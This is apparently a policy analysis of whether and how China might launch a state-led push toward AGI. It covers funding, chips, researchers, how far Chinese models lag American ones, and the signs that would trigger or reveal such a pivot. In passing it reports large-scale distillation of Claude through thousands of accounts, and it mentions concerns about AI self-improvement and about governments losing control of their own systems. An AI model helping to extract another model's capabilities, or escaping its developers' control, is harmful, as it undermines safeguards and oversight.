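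The investment also did not give the state control of DeepSeek. Corporate records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* show that the October investors together hold 17.3 per cent of the company, in a round that valued it at about 615 billion yuan ($92 billion). If they all paid the same price, the state-owned investors acquired less than 5 per cent. In the first round, Liang Wenfeng required all outside investors except the national AI fund to give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless the company listed early. That exemption may matter more to Beijing than the money, since it gives the state a direct stake in a company whose founder otherwise limits investors' influence.

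The investors also include companies that control resources DeepSeek needs. SMIC makes processors, CXMT makes memory chips and China Mobile runs data centres. Their stakes don't entitle DeepSeek to priority access, but they would give officials a convenient group of companies to ask for help. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reports that the money was for training models, computing infrastructure and recruitment, and that DeepSeek was building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia.

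This shows that state institutions can increase their funding of an AGI laboratory more than twentyfold in four months, without a new plan or public announcement. The increase doesn't amount to a pivot, because there is no sign that the state diverted the 28 billion yuan from another purpose.

### Whether money or chips would run out first

China's AI companies are short of money too. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, forecasts that Chinese spending on AI infrastructure will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) and pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. American spending in 2026 is around $800 billion. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had 170 billion yuan left over after their investments in 2025, but in the first half of 2026 they spent 16 billion yuan more than they took in. Their other businesses depend on Chinese shoppers and advertisers, who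 are spending cautiously.

At recent rates, China's leading AI developers earn about $10.7 billion a year from their models, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Stan (2026), in *China's AI financing gap*, notes that this equals less than 8 per cent of the year's infrastructure spending. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of that spending is by telecoms and cloud companies, which also earn money by renting out the equipment. Even so, most of the money has to come from sources other than AI customers.

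Liang has said of DeepSeek, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, told The New York Times that in the long run finance would probably be more decisive than chips. Investors had become nervous by then, and the STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, had fallen 43 per cent since late July.

Private money came into Chinese AI laboratories very quickly. Four leading ones, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to 鞭牛士Bianews. This twentyfold increase required no government order. But private investors can leave just as quickly, so a serious national programme would need state money that stayed when share prices fell.

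Money is short partly because chips are scarce and therefore expensive. During the four months of DeepSeek's second funding round, the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. If DeepSeek had spent the whole 105.5 billion yuan on these servers, it would have got about 44,000 chips at the higher price, or about 220,000 at a fifth of that price. DeepSeek doubled its target partway through the round, partly because of these prices.

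Tencent's spending also suggests that, until recently, chips limited investment more than money did. Rhodium says Tencent's investment trended lower in 2025 because it struggled to get AI chips. Supply improved in 2026 as SMIC produced more, and by the middle of the year heavy investment had left the largest companies short of cash. Nvidia's H200 chips began to arrive in August, giving them more to buy. In November the US government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which could make chips the main constraint again.

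Chips would clearly limit a state-led pivot more than money would. 虎嗅网 reports that AI will account for only 1.5 to 2 per cent of China's total investment by 2027. Matching this year's American spending would cost around 5.4 trillion yuan, or roughly 6 to 9 per cent of that total. The government could order this spending, although it would be painful, particularly in a slowing economy. *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* (Boullenois, Tian and Gormley, 2024) found that the slowdown already leaves Beijing with less money for industrial policy. But the order would not produce enough chips to spend the money on, and extra money would mostly raise the price of those already on the market. Wright's argument is stronger for companies that must fund themselves under Beijing's present policy. Rhodium expects the state to keep favouring chipmakers over laboratories.

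### Who could lead a frontier training run

There is no reliable count of the people in China who could lead the training of a frontier model. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* describes an analysis of 172 researchers who worked on three generations of DeepSeek's models. If eight Chinese companies each had a team of that size, about 1,400 people would have relevant experience. Perhaps one in ten of them, or about 140, could lead such a project. Both numbers are guesses, but they suggest a group small enough for officials to know by name.

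Most of these researchers work for companies, and Lin (2026) says in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that all of China's frontier laboratories are within a two-hour flight of one another. Researchers already move between laboratories often, as companies including ByteDance and Tencent try to hire their rivals' best people, sometimes for millions. If the state wanted to gather a strong team, it could do much of this by offering pay and access to chips, probably within three to six months.

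Increasing the total number of researchers would take longer. Liang told investors that talent shortages in a new industry usually last two or three years, according to a leaked transcript of the meeting quoted in 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). DeepSeek has relied heavily on young people. More than 70 per cent of the 172 researchers were under 30, and more than 70 per cent had no doctorate. New graduates can evidently learn the work, but only if they have enough chips to practise on. Liang thinks the American lead in talent is largely a result of compute, because Chinese researchers can run fewer experiments.

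Money could make the existing researchers more productive almost at once. According to the transcript, half of DeepSeek's core researchers spend their time labelling data (preparing examples for a model to learn from) because the company can't afford American prices for high-quality labels. With state money, it could hire doctors, lawyers and engineers to do more of the labelling. This wouldn't free all of the researchers, because Liang also considers labelling essential at this stage, and some of it needs people who understand how the model learns.

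Huang Ping's proposal to move basic research from universities to companies would be a more fundamental change. Zhou reports that Huang also wants the leading company in each branch of AI to be in charge of training researchers, without having to follow the existing rules for judging scientists. For language models, this would add less than Huang implies, since most people with frontier experience have already left the universities. It might help more with ideas that companies neglect, provided the companies didn't assign the new researchers to products. University researchers could join companies on secondment within months, but changing how China trains and promotes scientists would take years, which is too long to help if AGI were close.

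### Keeping researchers and companies in China

The state also has ways to stop people and technology from leaving. In July 2026 the commentator Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, advised Liang and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin not to go to the United States, according to a headline on China.com. Hu's advice has no legal force. An exit ban could take effect almost immediately, but it wouldn't make the researchers it kept in China any more useful. It could also discourage Chinese researchers working abroad from coming home, since they might not be able to leave again. Beijing would want those researchers badly in a pivot, because hiring someone who has already trained a frontier model is much quicker than teaching a graduate.

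Beijing used stronger powers when Chinese regulators ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. Semafor's *China's AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) reports that in August some of Manus's former investors bought it back. By October Manus had raised more than $500 million, was hiring heavily and was reopening its Beijing office, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026).

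The Manus order shows that regulators can reverse a foreign takeover even when the buyer is one of the world's richest companies, and that Manus may have little trouble raising money afterwards. It is weak evidence of interest in AGI, because AI Plus is supposed to spread agents, and a government with no interest in AGI might also want to keep a successful company. The order may also give founders a reason to leave China earlier, before they have built a company whose sale regulators would want to block.

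### One champion, a consortium or subsidised rivals

If Beijing decided to pursue AGI, it would have to choose how far to merge the laboratories. It could give the best chips and people to one national champion, as in ChinaTalk's third scenario. It could form a consortium in which companies kept their own staff but shared a large cluster and their results. Or it could subsidise several competing laboratories.

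Some industry leaders agree that China has too many laboratories. By mid-2023 it had at least 130 large language models, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the rush to build them a waste of computing power. Li thought two or three really good models would be enough for business customers, according to NBR's *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024*. Liang also complains in the transcript that China scatters its resources while the United States concentrates its own in about three companies. He expects the Chinese industry to shrink to three or four companies.

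A merger would save the most on large training runs, because five laboratories that each train a similar model use five sets of chips to learn much the same thing. A single laboratory could use those chips to train one much larger model, or to run more experiments first. It would also spend less on poaching staff.

But separate laboratories try different things. Suppose that reaching AGI requires one new idea, and that each of five laboratories has an independent one-in-five chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 67 per cent, so to do as well, a merged laboratory would have to be more than three times as likely to find the idea as any one of the five. In practice the laboratories read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so their chances are not independent and competition adds less than this. The example also assumes that every laboratory has enough chips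 to test its idea. If none does, five laboratories are only slightly more likely to succeed than one.

Chinese laboratories already get some of the benefits of a merger. Most publish their models' parameters, and Liang says in the transcript that he is willing to tell competitors such as Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot how to reproduce DeepSeek's work. A merger would therefore add more by pooling chips than by pooling knowledge. If a national champion became secretive, the other laboratories would lose a source of ideas.

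Retaining researchers is the other problem with a merger. Liang describes keeping his team together as perhaps DeepSeek's only core interest. He wants researchers to have about half their time free for their own ideas, and DeepSeek has no performance targets. If officials put them under a manager from Alibaba or Zhipu, employees who chose that way of working might leave, or work less well if they couldn't. Zhipu and MiniMax also have public shareholders, who would expect compensation.

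Provincial governments would also resist, because a province would lose taxes, jobs and prestige if its favoured laboratory were merged into a national champion based elsewhere. Lin counts more than 30 provincial governments that back AI companies of their own choosing, sometimes ones based in other provinces. Anhui's development plan cites competition with other regions as the reason for its AI investment and doesn't mention national security as a motive.

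Beijing's record with less ambitious consolidation is poor. The Politburo has campaigned against ruinous price competition, but Wang finds no meaningful results so far beyond a handful of mergers and some voluntary pledges. She suggests officials may not try very hard because price wars, though they ruin investors, make AI cheap, which a policy of adoption needs. ByteDance cut the price of one model by 99 per cent in May 2024, and DeepSeek made a 75 per cent cut permanent two years later. A single champion would have little reason to offer such prices, so merging the laboratories could set back AI Plus even before anyone diverted its chips.

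### A rough timetable

The estimates below assume that Party leaders give a clear order and that companies mostly obey. They allow about six months to gather identical chips at one site, another six for the training run and about three for further training and tests. The consortium takes longer because its members have to agree on who gets the chips and what to train.

| | National champion | Consortium | Subsidised rivals |
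|---|---|---|---|
| New state money arrives | 1–3 months | 3–6 months | 1–4 months |
| Core team is in place | 3–6 months | 3–6 months | Already in place |
| Large cluster is ready | 6–9 months | 9–12 months | Each company uses its own |
| First model too large for any one company today | 15–18 months | 18–24 months | 2 years or more |
| Main risk | The state picks the wrong laboratory or its staff leave | Companies hold back their best people and ideas | Chips stay scattered |

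The champion's schedule is the easiest to disrupt, since a few resignations could delay it by more time than the merger saved. Subsidies would improve models fastest, because laboratories could spend the money on models they were already developing. But they would be the slowest way to produce a much larger model, since the companies would be bidding for the same scarce chips.

A mixture would probably work better. Beijing could leave the laboratories independent, lend one of them a large cluster for a fixed period and require it to share what it learned. This would take about as long as creating a champion but avoid most of the disruption to staff. If the first laboratory failed, officials could give the cluster to another. The companies that lost chips would still object, so the plan would need an order from the top of the Party.

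## Whether a late start could catch up, and what Beijing could do if not

A fast follower can safely wait only while it can still catch up. China's leading laboratories have stayed within months of the American ones during a period when people did most AI research and American companies let much of what they learned leak out, but both of those conditions are changing.

### How far behind Chinese models are

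The lowest recent estimate of the lag is three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached Kimi's score of 337 on an index designed to compare models over time, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since reached 368.

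The lag in hacking ability is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months before. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute had measured a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap grew. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like it had "now arrived". Zhipu released GLM-5.3 openly, and Beijing evidently did not stop it.

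Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, China's less mature chip technology and an American crackdown on copying.

Timing explains some of the difference between these estimates. A model's lag grows by a day every day until its maker releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November.

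The choice of tests matters more. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the lower figures probably understate the lag. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, made its main index harder in October by adding more private questions, realistic software engineering and scientific research. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Qi thinks the new version is fairer, because what now matters is whether a model can finish long and difficult work by itself.

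The trend also depends on which test is used. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) extended a line through the Artificial Analysis scores and found that the lag would disappear on 3 December 2026. He didn't believe it, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka found a lag of 93 days on 3 December, so Dborin's doubts were justified.

Other broad measures give similar results. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that models can complete. Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate for most purposes, and three months is the optimistic end.

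All these estimates compare released models, and American laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. Anthropic opened Mythos to the public two months after disclosing it, so counting from the public release makes the lag two months shorter than counting from the disclosure. Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, but if American companies hold theirs back for longer, as seems likely with systems they consider dangerous, the true lag is longer than the published estimates.

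### What kept the lag short

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides the sources of Chinese capability into those China supplies itself and those it gets from the United States. China supplies some of its own compute, talent and data. The American sources are smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, purchased practice environments for training models, help from American models, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

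China has been able to import methods easily because researchers published them. After an American company demonstrated a new ability, Chinese engineers would read the papers, study the open software and find a less expensive way to get a similar result. DeepSeek added important ideas of its own for efficient design, which made up for some of its shortage of chips. Researchers who returned from American companies could also bring knowledge that nobody had written down.

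Distillation has become more valuable as models have learned to do longer tasks. In Qi's example of fixing a large computer program, the few lines of corrected code are worth less as training data than a record of how a strong model found the fault, planned a repair, ran tests and tried again when they failed. A laboratory that collects thousands of such records can teach its own model to work the same way, without repeating all the failed attempts that produced the original skill.

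According to Qi, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic disclosed a larger operation in September. These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, and the Chinese companies have not publicly confirmed the details. Nobody outside those companies knows how much of their progress came from distillation.

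Some of these routes are now closing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. One person familiar with the project attributed the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation, and said that a US rule restricting Chinese use of foreign data centres, in force since 19 November, could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute.

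Anonymous accounts of one late model are weak evidence, since large training runs often go wrong for other reasons. But they fit a Reuters report published nine days earlier. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes how distillation is spreading in China and could undercut the chip controls. Companies that relied more heavily on distillation would suffer more from losing it.

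Developers may also be publishing fewer of their most important methods. When outside evaluators examined how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in the autumn, the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

China can still pursue efficient design and hiring. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three or four times as large. But an advantage in efficiency is harder to keep than it used to be. American companies can easily read what DeepSeek publishes, and Qi notes that some OpenAI and Google models now compete on cost as well as ability.

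### The American speed-up

Evaluators from METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and the use of AI. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

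The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. When it included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. The evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, which are easier to measure and perhaps easier to improve on.

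The cause of the current acceleration matters most for China, because a speed-up that came from better models could reinforce itself, while one that came from a burst of hiring or a single clever idea would probably fade. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and that they saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

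Five days later the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group published quickly and said its modelling might contain errors. Its new forecast also relies heavily on METR's estimate, so the two shouldn't count as independent warnings.

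### How three months becomes nine

Suppose that Chinese laboratories make one month of progress each month, while the American leader makes *k* times as much. The gap, measured by how long the Chinese laboratories would need to cover it at their own pace, grows by *k* − 1 each month:

gap after *t* months = starting gap + (*k* − 1) × *t*

If the leader starts three months ahead and moves twice as fast, the gap after six months is 3 + (2 − 1) × 6 = 9 months. The table shows the gap at other speeds.

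| *k* | Where the figure comes from | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Mozilla's task-length trends | 1.2 months | None, since China draws level after 10 months |
| 1 | Equal pace | 3 months | 3 months |
| 1.4 | METR's estimate with other companies included | 5.4 months | 7.8 months |
| 2 | METR's main estimate | 9 months | 15 months |
| 3 | The top of METR's plausible range | 15 months | 27 months |

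The top row shows that the follower has sometimes improved faster than the leader. Mozilla found that the length of task open-weight models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

Raschka's measure of the lag would hide much of the growth in the gap. He counts how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and a leader moving twice as fast covers nine months of Chinese progress in four and a half. Officials in Beijing might therefore see the published lag rise from three months to four and a half, which looks like ordinary variation, when their laboratories would need nine months to reach the current American level.

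But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so *k* would be 2 only if Chinese laboratories were still moving at Anthropic's old pace. The recent record suggests that they have sped up too. If the gap had been three months in October 2025 and *k* had been 2 since then, the gap would have grown to 17 months of Chinese progress by December 2026, and Raschka's method would have shown a lag of about eight and a half months. He found a lag of three months, and even the hacking comparison gives only six or seven.

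Distillation may explain part of this. A better Claude makes Anthropic's own researchers faster, but any Chinese laboratory that can collect its answers can also use them to train a better model. Some of the American acceleration then reaches China a few months later, and *k* stays near 1. Qi worries most that American companies are cutting off distillation just as they use their models more in their own research. If they succeed, the short lags of 2026 will be a poor guide to how far behind China is in 2027.

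A late national programme would have to do more than match the American pace. If it raised Chinese progress to *f* times its present speed, the time to close the gap would be

gap ÷ (*f* − *k*)

If the leader were nine months ahead and moving at double speed (*k* = 2), China would close the gap in nine months by tripling its pace. Doubling its pace would only stop the gap from growing. A national champion might need 15 to 18 months to produce its first very large model. If Chinese companies otherwise carried on as before, a three-month gap would grow to between 18 and 21 months before that model was ready. China could probably start late and still catch a leader moving at the old pace, but it would need a much better method or a stolen model to catch one that stayed twice as fast.

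### What would break the arithmetic

The formula assumes that *k* stays the same, which it probably won't. Research could run short of compute, because an AI that thinks of experiments quickly still needs chips to run them. Qi also expects training costs and diminishing returns to limit how far self-improvement can go. These limits would slow the leader but wouldn't put China ahead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If chips became the limit on research, the United States would still have the advantage, with about seven times as much compute.

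Chinese laboratories could also automate their own research. Suppose the American pace doubles now and the Chinese pace doubles six months later. The gap grows by six months, to nine months of work at the old Chinese pace, and then stops growing. At the new pace, China could do that work in four and a half months, a lag many fast followers would accept. Fast following fails as a hedge if the leader doubles its pace again before the follower has doubled once, and keeps doing so.

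American companies might slow down too. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of news reports, records that in late November Anthropic delayed training its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement over safety concerns. OpenAI then joined Anthropic's call for a slower pace without making specific commitments. If the leader moved at half the Chinese pace, a three-month gap would close in six months.

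But China might not keep up its pace during a pause. tilmanr and Schaeffer think the important question for Americans is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, and the answer depends on how much of China's progress is its own. If much of it comes from copying each new American model, Chinese laboratories would slow down soon after American ones did. Beijing has as much reason as Washington to want the answer, and Chinese companies are in a better position to provide it.

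### What Beijing could do instead of racing

If China's leaders decided that it could not catch up, they could negotiate, steal, threaten or accept second place. The value of each choice changes as AGI gets closer. CNAS divides the approach to AGI into four phases: China and the United States are both pursuing it, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. In the middle two, the country in front is assumed here to be the United States. The phases could be hard to tell apart if nobody knows exactly when AGI arrives.

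While both countries are still pursuing AGI, Beijing has little reason to choose just one option. It can follow at low cost, collect what American secrets it can, and use its talks with Washington to ask for chips and time. Its present policy already comes close to accepting second place for now. Threats would be the worst option because they would give Washington a reason to cut off China's remaining access to American chips and ideas while China still needed them.

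If the United States were close to AGI, Beijing would probably prefer a deal to slow AI development. It has good reason to refuse one while the American lead is stable, but once that lead is growing every month, a pause would stop the gap from widening. Washington would then have less to gain from a deal, though it might still agree if it feared losing control of its own systems. Beijing would also want proof that American laboratories had stopped, which is hard to get when the best models are secret.

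Stealing a model would look most attractive in the same phase. It could close the gap overnight, and Chinese engineers could use the stolen model in their own research. But they would still have far fewer chips to run it on than the Americans, who would start to pull ahead again, and China would need to steal the next model. Espionage could therefore let China catch up after a late start without putting it in the lead.

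China's desperate option would be coercion, such as cutting off rare-earth exports, sabotaging data centres or threatening Taiwan. CNAS advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and Chinese planners could easily rehearse stopping the United States. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that each government fears the other's AGI more than a catastrophe caused by its own, so each would rush out an unfinished system to get there first. This argument depends on the winner gaining an almost unlimited advantage, which CNAS doubts. It also fits the leader better than the follower, because a country nine months behind has no unfinished AGI to rush out. For China, acting first would mean attacking the American project, with a serious risk of war.

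If the United States already had AGI and China didn't, an attack would be even more dangerous, because AGI could bring new military capabilities, according to CNAS. Beijing would then probably accept second place in public and try to copy the system in private. CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to do much the same, by reverse-engineering or stealing AGI if China gets it first. How long Beijing tolerated being second would depend on American behaviour. If Washington sold access to the system and didn't interfere with Chinese laboratories, China could use AGI in its factories while it worked on its own version. If Washington used its lead to stop that work, accepting second place might make it permanent, and Beijing could begin to see threats that had looked reckless as reasonable.

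Once both countries had AGI, negotiation would become attractive again, and each would now have something to give up. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes an argument that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, and a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Beijing might welcome an arrangement that treated it as Washington's equal and kept other countries from building dangerous systems. But it has spent years promising developing countries a share in AI, and its companies give their best models away. A cartel would have to end those giveaways, since two governments can't control a technology that anyone can download.

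## What would trigger a pivot and what would reveal one

A trigger is something Chinese leaders could observe that would lead them to pivot to AGI, while an indicator is something outsiders could observe that would show a pivot had begun. For example, an American laboratory automating its research might trigger a pivot, but outsiders could not infer from this whether Beijing had reacted. They would have good evidence that Beijing had pivoted if Huawei suddenly sent most of its chips to one laboratory, even if they did not know why.

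### How news of AI reaches the leadership

The most formal channel is the Politburo study session, where a lecturer usually explains a subject and recommends policies before the members discuss it. People's Daily lists 16 sessions between October 2022 and October 2024, and 12 of them had a lecturer. None was about AI, although ChatGPT came out soon after the first. The study session on AI came only in April 2025, two years after the Politburo's statement on AGI.

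The Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025 had only one lecturer, so the choice of lecturer mattered a great deal. Zheng Nanning, who gave the lecture, thinks AGI has to act in the physical world. A lecturer who expected language models to automate AI research within two years would probably have left the members more worried about how much time they had.

Scientists also influence policy documents, though slowly. Qian finds close parallels between the 15th Five-Year Plan and what leading researchers had already said. In 2024 Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, described combining generalist and specialist AI as a path to AGI, and in March 2026 the planners called for general-purpose and industry-specific models to advance together. The parallels don't prove that Zhou persuaded anyone. If he did, his idea took about two years to reach the national plan, which is too slow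 if AGI is a year away.

Some senior scientists would also tell the leaders there is no hurry. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the views of Huang Tiejun, who chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Huang wrote in 2015 about machines that could improve themselves, but his forecasts for AGI have stayed around 2045.

Company founders know more about current models, and they talk to regulators regularly and informally, according to ChinaTalk. But their advice is hard to rely on because they want things from the government. For example, a founder who needs chips has reason to say that the Americans are about to pull far ahead, and one who fears regulation has reason to call the same news routine.

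Foreign executives have a different bias. On 13 October 2026 Ding Xuexiang, who chairs the Party's science and technology commission, discussed AI with the advisory board of Tsinghua University's business school. The board's chairman, Tim Cook, ran Apple for years, and Apple was one of the first companies to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. Ding could have asked what the model was like to use. But Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that the visitors praised China's achievements in AI and promised to stay committed to the Chinese market.

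The intelligence services might be the only people able to tell the leaders about models that American companies have not released. They also look for threats to the Party and tend to see them. VandeHei reports that one ministry's chief warns of "cognitive warfare against China". That ministry could describe American propaganda tools accurately but miss a change in how fast American laboratories do research.

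People in these channels may also keep quiet. Logogram notes that shrewd Chinese experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines but have considerable freedom where the leadership hasn't made up its mind. Xi has repeatedly praised AI Plus, so an adviser who thought it was the wrong priority would be taking a risk by saying so. Their silence could delay a pivot and then make it abrupt, because once Xi showed an interest in AGI, the same advisers would have a strong incentive to agree with him.

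### Ranking the triggers

The main possible triggers for a pivot, from easiest to hardest to dismiss, are company claims, benchmark results, proven automation of research, a military or cyber demonstration, and a crash programme by the American government.

Company claims come first because American executives profit from them, which makes them easier to dismiss. Claims with a deadline are harder to ignore. Qian recounts that in January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI could do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. Chinese officials can check that prediction by asking their own software companies.

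Benchmark results are more objective, but private tests suggest a much longer lag for China than public ones do, so an adviser can make the lag look longer or shorter by choosing which results to show. Officials who care about adoption can also reply that cheap models are good enough. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of US–China competition written for the bank's corporate clients, argues that leaderboard gaps often overstate differences in real use.

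Proof that AI had automated AI research would be the most relevant evidence, since it bears directly on whether a small lead could become permanent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a Washington forum where about 80 people discussed which warning signs governments should watch for. They thought benchmarks were poor guides to strategic risk and preferred signs such as an AI's ability to automate research or work alone for long periods. One speaker defined AGI as a system that could "automate the process of automation".

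But most of the proof would be inside American companies. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, so a Chinese sceptic could reasonably say that a company with something to sell had let outsiders see only part of the case. The same acceleration in a Chinese laboratory would be much harder to dismiss. If DeepSeek or Zhipu found that its own agents had doubled its pace, its founder could show officials the records. The most persuasive evidence of American progress might therefore be Chinese laboratories' own results, some months later.

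A military or cyber demonstration needs less explanation, because a minister can understand a power cut without understanding how a model works. Mythos was a mild version of this, and Beijing responded mainly with controls and diplomacy. An actual attack on Chinese systems would be more alarming, though leaders might not know what had happened. JPMorganChase notes that AI can make it harder to tell whether an operation was deliberate, accidental or unexpected behavior by the system. It also expects military AI to gradually improve intelligence, logistics and decisions, in which case there may never be one dramatic demonstration.

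An American government crash programme would be the hardest signal to dismiss. Beijing could not call it salesmanship if Washington took chips from companies and money from other programmes. Chinese leaders would probably conclude that American officials had seen convincing secret evidence and meant to keep whatever they built. They could be wrong about the evidence, since governments also make expensive mistakes. China responded to SDI without copying it, and could do the same here. But a crash programme would weaken the case for waiting by making a lasting American lead look more likely and more harmful.

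According to JPMorganChase, the Biden administration moved toward restricting China's access to technology because it assumed that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China got it first. Chinese leaders who came to believe the same about the United States might change course just as firmly, though they have fewer supplies they could deny it and would have to do more of the building themselves.

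The most likely trigger is probably automated research combined with a hostile American act. The first could convince China's scientists that AGI was close, and the second could convince its politicians that coming second was intolerable. Either alone might not be enough, because leaders who believe AGI is near may still expect to copy it, and those who fear the United States may still prefer to spend the money on missiles.

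### What outsiders could observe

The table compares signs of ordinary policy with signs of a pivot.

| Indicator | Ordinary policy | Pivot | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official language | Planners want to "explore" AGI and give AI Plus far more attention | Party leaders set a goal and a date, and name a body responsible | Ordinary, with new warnings about self-improvement |
| Compute allocation | Companies decide how to use their own chips | The state moves chips from other firms to a few laboratories | No visible transfer |
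| Funding | State investors take small stakes in many firms | AGI laboratories gain money that other programmes lose | Rising at DeepSeek, no known cuts elsewhere |
| Control of researchers | Researchers change employers freely | The state assigns them to a project and limits their travel | Mostly ordinary, with exit bans on Manus's founders |
| Secrecy | Laboratories publish their methods | Leading researchers at several laboratories stop publishing | Still publishing, even on self-improvement |
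| Model release | Companies decide what to release | The state withholds the best models even from paying customers | Mixed, with the top model open and some others closed |
| Chip purchases | Import limits protect Chinese chipmakers | Beijing buys all the foreign chips it can | Nvidia's H200s arriving, no sign of a rush |

Official language is the easiest indicator to watch and to misread. In September the Foreign Ministry said China "respects the U.S. formulation" after Donald Trump renamed AI "super intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Someone counting mentions of superintelligence in Chinese statements might have mistaken this courtesy for a new ambition. The Politburo's economic instructions are better evidence, because officials have to carry them out. On 30 July, after Anthropic's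 announcements about Mythos and self-improvement, the Politburo called for deeper implementation of AI Plus and better AI governance, People's Daily reported.

Analysts could also miss a real pivot. Qian warns that Western analysts listen for terms that Chinese researchers have no incentive to use, and expects that if Beijing did decide to race, it would not simply copy the American approach. It might put much more money into robots that learn from the physical world. Local governments already pay for "boot camps" where hundreds of robots practise ordinary tasks. Such a pivot would look very much like AI Plus, and an analyst who watched only for giant training runs could overlook it.

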